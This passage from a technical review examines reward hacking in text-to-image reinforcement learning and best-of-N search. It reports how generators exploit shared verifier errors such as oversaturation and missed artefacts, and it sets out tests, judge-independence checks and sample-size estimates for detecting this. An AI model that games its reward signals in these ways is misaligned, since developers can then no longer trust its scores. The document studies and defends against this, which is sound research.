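Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both generates and interprets images. They used HPS alone, an object detector called Grounding DINO alone, a vision-language model that judges prompt match alone, and HPS together with the detector. HPS led to bright, oversaturated images, and the detector led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. GPT-4o then judged the results on WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge as well as appearance.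 For the 7-billion-parameter model, some of the scores were:

| Rewards used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Each reward alone made the images less realistic, while the two together made them slightly more realistic and did better than either alone on all three measures. This is good evidence for combining rewards that measure different things. But images from the combination still tended to be oversaturated, and every reward setting produced structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

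To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible artefact, and checked which image each verifier scored higher:

| Verifier | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
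| VLM judging prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

This test transfers to noise search more easily than the training results do, because it only measures how the verifiers score existing images. HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA gave the higher score to the flawed image more often than to the clean one. Those two must have been wrong together on at least 38 of the 202 pairs, since their errors add up to 240.

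A majority vote of HPS, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward would be right on only about 56 percent of the pairs even if their mistakes were unrelated, compared with 68 percent for ImageReward alone (counting a tie as half right). Overlap between their mistakes could lower the majority vote's accuracy further.

One of the paper's examples uses the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". HPS gave the flawed image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227. The prompt-match judge gave the flawed image 1.0 and the clean one 0.60, and the object detector gave both 0.9. An ensemble of the three would choose the flawed image, and the developer would see no disagreement that might reveal the error.

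Shared errors can also make verifiers' scores rise together during training. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score, that score rose by 7.3 percent and ICT, another measure of prompt match, rose by 6.2 percent, but two preference scores fell by 2.8 and 4.4 percent. A developer who combined only CLIP and ICT would have seen both scores rise and missed the drop in preference scores. Some of the improvement in prompt match may have been real.

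### The audit of 205 failures

Ban and colleagues used a broader combination than Hong and colleagues did. Their reward covered people's preferences, whether the image contained everything the prompt requested, and, for strict prompts, whether it avoided unrequested additions. They then examined 205 failures of the best generator trained this way and found two recurring faults, unrequested garbled text and a drift towards photographic style. Their detectors, described earlier, were built to catch these faults. One image had meaningless strings on a napkin. When another prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator followed it, but the trained one made something close to a photograph.

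The vision-language model that ran the detectors, Qwen3.6-27B, had also answered the original checklist questions. This suggests that the model could recognise the faults at least some of the time, but that the original questions didn't cover them well enough. If so, adding a question for the existing model can sometimes help more than adding another network.

The detectors didn't raise the win rate over the original generator, though, which was 64.2 percent without them and 63.5 percent with them. Clean text accounted for a larger share of the wins with the detectors (9 percent, up from 3), so they probably reduced the fault they targeted, but the generator got worse in other ways. The version without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Averaging the two generators' weights raised the win rate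 to 66.0 percent. Weights can't be averaged in a noise search, but the gain suggests that each set of rewards had blind spots the other partly covered.

When Ban and colleagues trained a different generator, Ideogram-4, they saw no clear hacking and added no detectors. A list of one generator's known artefacts may therefore be of little use for another.

### Which extra verifier to add

Adding a verifier from a different model family is the most general remedy, because it may also reduce errors that nobody has noticed. But the new verifier can still share the old one's biases. HPSv3 uses a different network from PickScore but also favors attractive faces, and ImageReward shares HPS's racial bias. The developer should therefore test the new verifier for the particular bias that matters.

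A rule-based check is narrower but easier to trust. For example, a program can read the lettering on a sign in the image and compare it with the text requested in the prompt. Ban and colleagues did this for Ideogram-4 after training damaged its lettering. A vision-language model transcribed the image without seeing the prompt, and a fixed formula gave credit for exact matches, near matches and individual words. The transcription can still be wrong, but its mistakes have little to do with taste, and hiding the prompt keeps the requested text from biasing it.

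A verifier that checks for one kind of error can miss others. The object detector Grounding DINO gave the same score to both images in 143 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, because it still detects an object, such as a racket, when that object is distorted.

For a known visual fault, the best-supported option is a detector such as Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The team started with a simple question and had a language model rewrite it repeatedly, using examples the detector had got wrong and keeping the wordings that worked best. The final version mentions odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The process used only about 200 labelled examples.

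ArtifactReward was right on 80 percent of the 202 pairs. This may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the examples used to improve the question seem to come from the same small collection. The training results are more convincing because they come from separate benchmarks. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO raised realism from 0.570 to 0.647 and left consistency unchanged. Aesthetic quality fell from 0.676 to 0.588, partly because the images were less saturated, which many users would probably accept.

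How much a detector like this helps a noise search depends on how the fault affects the other verifiers' scores. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates have the fault, and the detector rejects 80 percent of those and, by mistake, 20 percent of the clean ones. That leaves 6 flawed candidates and 56 clean ones. If the fault doesn't affect the ensemble's scores, the chance of picking a flawed image falls from 30 percent to about 10 percent. If the fault raises those scores a lot, the ensemble will probably still pick one of the 6 flawed candidates, so the detector will make almost no difference.

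Averaging the detector's ranking with the verifiers' rankings has a similar limit. Suppose three verifiers all rank a flawed image first among 64 candidates, which earns it 64 points from each. If the verifiers' rankings of the other candidates are unrelated, the best of those candidates will average about 53 points across the three verifiers and the detector. The detector then has to rank the flawed image in roughly the bottom third to stop it from winning. A mildly low ranking won't be enough, so it is safer to reject images that the detector clearly flags.

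When the shared error is a preference for something measurable, the developer can also correct the score directly. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness with a separate model and adjusted the verifier's score with a simple linear formula:

adjusted score = score + b₀ × attractiveness + b₁.

They chose b₀ and b₁ to minimize both the adjusted score's dependence on attractiveness and the change in the scores. They fitted these values on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. After correction, it was at most 0.11 in all 20 combinations of verifier and generator. The correction would work equally well on an ensemble's average score. However, it only makes sense for prompts that don't mention attractiveness, and it depends on the separate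 model's estimate being sound.

Someone has to notice the fault before either the correction or the detectors can address it. It is therefore sensible to copy Ban and colleagues' procedure of running the search with the planned ensemble, looking through the failures for recurring faults, and only then deciding which extra check to add.

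## Checking whether the ensemble is being exploited

Looking through failures shows what goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble still beats a simpler method. A developer can find that out with a test in five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the held-out judge and the main comparison before running any search.
2. Compare the ensemble's choices with random picks and with the choices of each verifier alone, at equal cost.
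3. Plot the judge's score against the number of candidates.
4. Leave each verifier out in turn and use it as an extra judge.
5. Ask people to compare the winning images without telling them which method chose which.

### Deciding in advance

A developer who picks the judge, the prompts and the search size after seeing the results can nearly always find a combination that makes the ensemble look better than it is. Bhatnagar (2026) avoided this in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* by fixing the verifier, the number of candidates, the judging rule and the deciding comparison in a written plan before generating any test images. The study tested whether the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is as likely to match the prompt as a single image from a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

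The plan used 87 development prompts to choose settings and 398 other prompts for the test. A shortcut that dropped weak candidates early lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on the development prompts but by 7.2 points on the test prompts. An ensemble's members, weights and number of candidates can also do worse on new prompts than on the prompts used to choose them, so the developer should choose all of them on development prompts. The developer should also pick the best single verifier on development prompts, because the top scorer among several on the test prompts may have come first by chance.

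### What makes a judge independent

Rawal and colleagues keep the verifier used for selection separate from the evaluation metric. But a judge that took no part in the selection can still make the same mistakes as the verifiers. How likely this is depends on the judge's model family, its training data and the question it answers.

Models with different names can be closely related. Bhatnagar selected images with InternVL3.5-8B and judged them with Qwen3-VL-8B, but InternVL3.5-8B's language model is also a Qwen3 model. VideoScore2, the video scorer by He and colleagues, is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ArtifactReward detector uses the same model, so VideoScore2 would be a poor choice for judging an ensemble that contains it. VideoScore2 also learned from explanations written by Claude 4 Sonnet and may have picked up some of Claude's tendencies in critiquing.

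Asking a different question helps less than one might hope. Bhatnagar's verifier answered one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt, while the VLM judge answered separate questions about its parts. A second judge used an object detector. People and both judges then assessed the same 796 images, two per prompt:

| Judge | Best-of-16 images judged correct | Fine-tuned model's images judged correct |
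|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |

People rated best-of-16 lower by 5.5 points. The VLM's scores showed practically no difference, and the detector's scores showed a gap about twice as large as the human gap.

The VLM judge went wrong because it accepted 34.7 percent of the incorrect best-of-16 images but only 18.8 percent of the fine-tuned model's incorrect images. Another VLM had selected the best-of-16 images, so the incorrect ones tended to contain mistakes that VLMs miss. Two further VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, made the same error. The detector had the opposite bias. It accepted 89.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's correct images but only 78.9 percent of the correct best-of-16 images, probably in part because the fine-tuning had used a similar detector as its reward.

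A judge can be accurate on random images and still be unreliable on selected ones. The developer should have people label some of the images each method selects, then calculate how often the judge accepts wrong images and rejects right ones. If those rates differ between methods, the judge favours one of them. Using two judges of different kinds also helps, because their disagreements show where people need to decide.

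### How well VLM judges agree with people

On simple questions, current VLMs agree with people fairly well. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making images from several reference pictures, compared VLM answers with the majority vote of five annotators on 5,924 yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro each agreed with the majority about 85 percent of the time, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B agreed 80 percent.

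VLMs agree with people less about visual artefacts than about relevance to the prompt. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the rank correlation between VLM and human ratings of relevance was 0.70, about as high as between two people. For artefacts, the VLM agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and it was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts.

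Hong and colleagues found something similar when they tested UnifiedReward, a VLM fine-tuned to score images, on their pairs of clean and flawed images. It scored the clean image higher in 86 of the 202 pairs, the flawed one higher in 24, and both the same in the other 92. This is worrying because several common verifiers have the same weakness, and people are still better at judging artefacts.

Image order can also affect which image a VLM chooses. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) showed VLMs three or four images for each of 300 prompts and checked their choices against human ratings from 0 to 1. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the first image 49 percent of the time, against 28 percent expected by chance. Its choices beat random picks by only 0.039, while choosing by CLIP similarity beat them by 0.069.

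Showing the images in three different orders and taking the most frequent choice raised the small model's advantage to 0.065. The 8-billion-parameter version hardly favoured the first position and beat random picks by 0.097, but reordering still changed its choice on 43 percent of prompts. Discarding every choice that changed with the order worked well for the small model but mostly removed good choices for the larger one, so a developer who changes the judge has to recheck the filter.

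MLLM judges can also favor the outputs of particular models, a bias that *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines in image captioning. It should matter less here because all the candidates come from the same generator.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

With random search, the developer can generate one pool of candidates per prompt, score every candidate with every verifier, and apply each selection method to the same pool. The random baseline then needs no extra images, since the expected judge score of a random pick is the average judge score over the pool. The highest judge score in each pool is the upper limit for any selection method.

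Bhatnagar's results show why both reference points are useful. These are the shares of images that both automatic judges accepted, with 16 candidates per prompt:

| Method of choosing | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 41.2% |
| PickScore | 46.5% |
| CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| VLM verifier | 58.8% |
| Perfect choice, according to the judges | 75.6% |

PickScore achieved only about 15 percent of the possible improvement, and the VLM about half. A large remaining gap means the verifiers fail to select good candidates that exist. If even the best candidate is often wrong, the developer needs a better generator or different prompts.

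A faster verifier can choose among more candidates in the same amount of time. At the speeds measured by Riise and colleagues, ImageReward can choose among 145 images in 120 seconds, while an ensemble of all four of their verifiers can choose among 88. Comparing both on 88 images would not account for the extra time the ensemble takes.

### Reading the curve

The same pool can show how the results change with the number of candidates. Suppose it contains m images, sorted by one verifier's score from lowest to highest. In a random draw of n of them, the image in place r wins only if the other n − 1 all come from the r − 1 images below it. The probability of this is

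C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each image's judge score by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected judge score at n. This works for a single verifier but not for average rank, because an image's ranks depend on which other images are in the draw. For the ensemble, the developer can instead draw several hundred random groups of n images, rank each group afresh and average the judge's scores for the winners.

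*If the ensemble's scores rise while the judge's score stays flat*, the search is probably selecting outputs that the verifiers wrongly score highly. But the judge's score may also be flat because it is already near its maximum, as Gemini's grades for visual quality were, or because the judge can't detect the improvement. To tell which, the developer can ask people to compare winners from a small and a large search. A judge's score that rises and then falls, as word accuracy did in the audio study, is clearer evidence of hacking.

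Some increase in disagreement between verifiers is normal as the number of candidates, n, grows. Suppose two verifiers' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.34, the value implied for CLIPScore and ImageReward on DrawBench. The candidate the first verifier scores highest out of 10 will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the first verifier and 0.52 on the second. With 100 candidates, the figures are 2.51 and 0.85. The gap widens from 1.02 to 1.66, but the second score also rises. The warning sign is a second score that rises and then falls as n grows, because the first verifier's highest scores then come from something that lowers the second's.

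*If the verifiers agree but people object*, the verifiers probably share a mistake. Seo paired the small Qwen model with an even smaller VLM, SmolVLM2. On the 59 prompts where the two chose the same image, their choice was 0.060 worse than a random pick. On the other prompts, Qwen's choice was 0.064 better than random. Both models favoured images shown early, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to quality. When Qwen agreed with CLIP, which scores each image separately, their shared choice was 0.099 better than random. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of quality when the verifiers are unlikely to share a bias.

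*The winners look alike.* To check this, the developer can repeat the whole search with fresh noise and measure whether the winners resemble each other more than random picks do. A small loss of diversity is normal. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026), selection lowered diversity by 1 to 5 percent. A much larger loss, or the same colours, pose or kind of face across unrelated prompts, suggests that the verifiers favour the same narrow range of outputs.

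### Leaving out one verifier at a time

An ensemble of three verifiers allows three further tests. In each one, two verifiers select the outputs and the third judges them. With random search, these tests can reuse the scores already collected, but a guided search has to be rerun for each test.

As with ReNO, it is reassuring if the omitted verifier also scores the winners above random picks, especially if it comes from a different model family.

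A small fall isn't necessarily a sign of hacking. Attractive images in the DrawBench results tend to have slightly lower CLIPScores. Because of this, the correlations implied by those results suggest that selecting with CLIPScore and ImageReward would lower the aesthetic score by about 0.06 points even if neither verifier made unusual errors. A fall that appears only in larger searches is more suspicious.

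The held-out judge should score these winners too. If removing a verifier doesn't lower the judge's scores, that verifier isn't contributing anything the judge can detect.

### How many human comparisons are enough

The final comparison should pit the ensemble against the best single verifier, not against ordinary output. Labellers should see the images in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. Bhatnagar gave both images for a prompt to the same person, so that a strict or lenient labeller affected both methods equally. A second person also labelled some images as a check, and in one such check the two labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images.

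Small tests often can't settle the question. If people prefer the ensemble's image for 55 percent of 200 prompts, the 95 percent interval is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200),

or about 48 to 62 percent. That includes 50 percent, so the result could be chance. It takes about 385 prompts before an observed preference of 55 percent excludes 50. Even then, if 55 percent is the true preference, the test has only about an even chance of detecting it, because half of all samples will come out lower. An 80 percent chance requires about twice as many prompts:

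| Preference for the ensemble | Prompts needed for the interval to exclude 50% | Prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | About 2,400 | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 385 | About 780 |
| 60% | About 97 | About 195 |

These figures count only prompts for which the two methods chose different images and the person had a preference. Several votes on the same prompt make its result more reliable, but five votes on each of 80 prompts don't provide as much evidence as votes on 400 different prompts.

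Testing on too few prompts can hide a gap between methods, as happened in Bhatnagar's study. A planned human comparison on 80 prompts put best-of-16 1.3 points behind the fine-tuned model, with an interval from 8.8 behind to 6.3 ahead. With all 398 prompts, the gap was 5.5 points and the interval excluded zero. In a repeat with newly drawn images, the gap was 6.5 points.

The average also combined very different results for different kinds of prompt. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object left of another, best-of-16 was 37 points behind. On the other 319 it was 2 points ahead, which could be chance. An ensemble may likewise be worth using for only some kinds of prompt, so the plan should name the groups to compare and include enough prompts in each.

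### Acting on the results

The developer should use the judge's curve to decide how many candidates to generate, stopping at the point where another doubling adds less than a minimum gain set in the plan. In Bhatnagar's test, going from 16 to 32 candidates raised accuracy from 58.8 to 60.3 percent. Many users would probably not consider that gain worth doubling the compute spent on generation. If the curve falls after a peak, the developer should use no more candidates than at the peak.

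Another option is to stop at the first image that a verifier accepts. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, this did better than always using the full number of attempts when both methods generated the same number of images on average. It needs a verifier with a fixed pass mark, which average rank doesn't provide. If a share q of the images is correct, and the verifier accepts correct images with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the first accepted image is correct with probability

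qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

With q = 0.4, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, an accepted image has a 76 percent chance of being correct, however many attempts it takes. If a hard prompt lowers q to 0.05, that chance falls to 20 percent.

If the ensemble does as well without one of its verifiers, the developer should drop that verifier to save time. If people keep objecting to the same fault, the developer should replace a verifier with one that detects that fault and rerun the test on new prompts, because the old prompts have influenced the design.

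Sampling randomly from the high-scoring candidates, with higher scores more likely to be picked, is a weaker remedy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, where larger searches increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Sampling helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of verifier error.

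An ensemble that doesn't clearly beat the best single verifier with the same compute isn't worth its extra complexity, and the developer is better off with the single verifier. If the single verifier doesn't clearly beat a random pick either, generating one image per prompt is enough until a better verifier is available.
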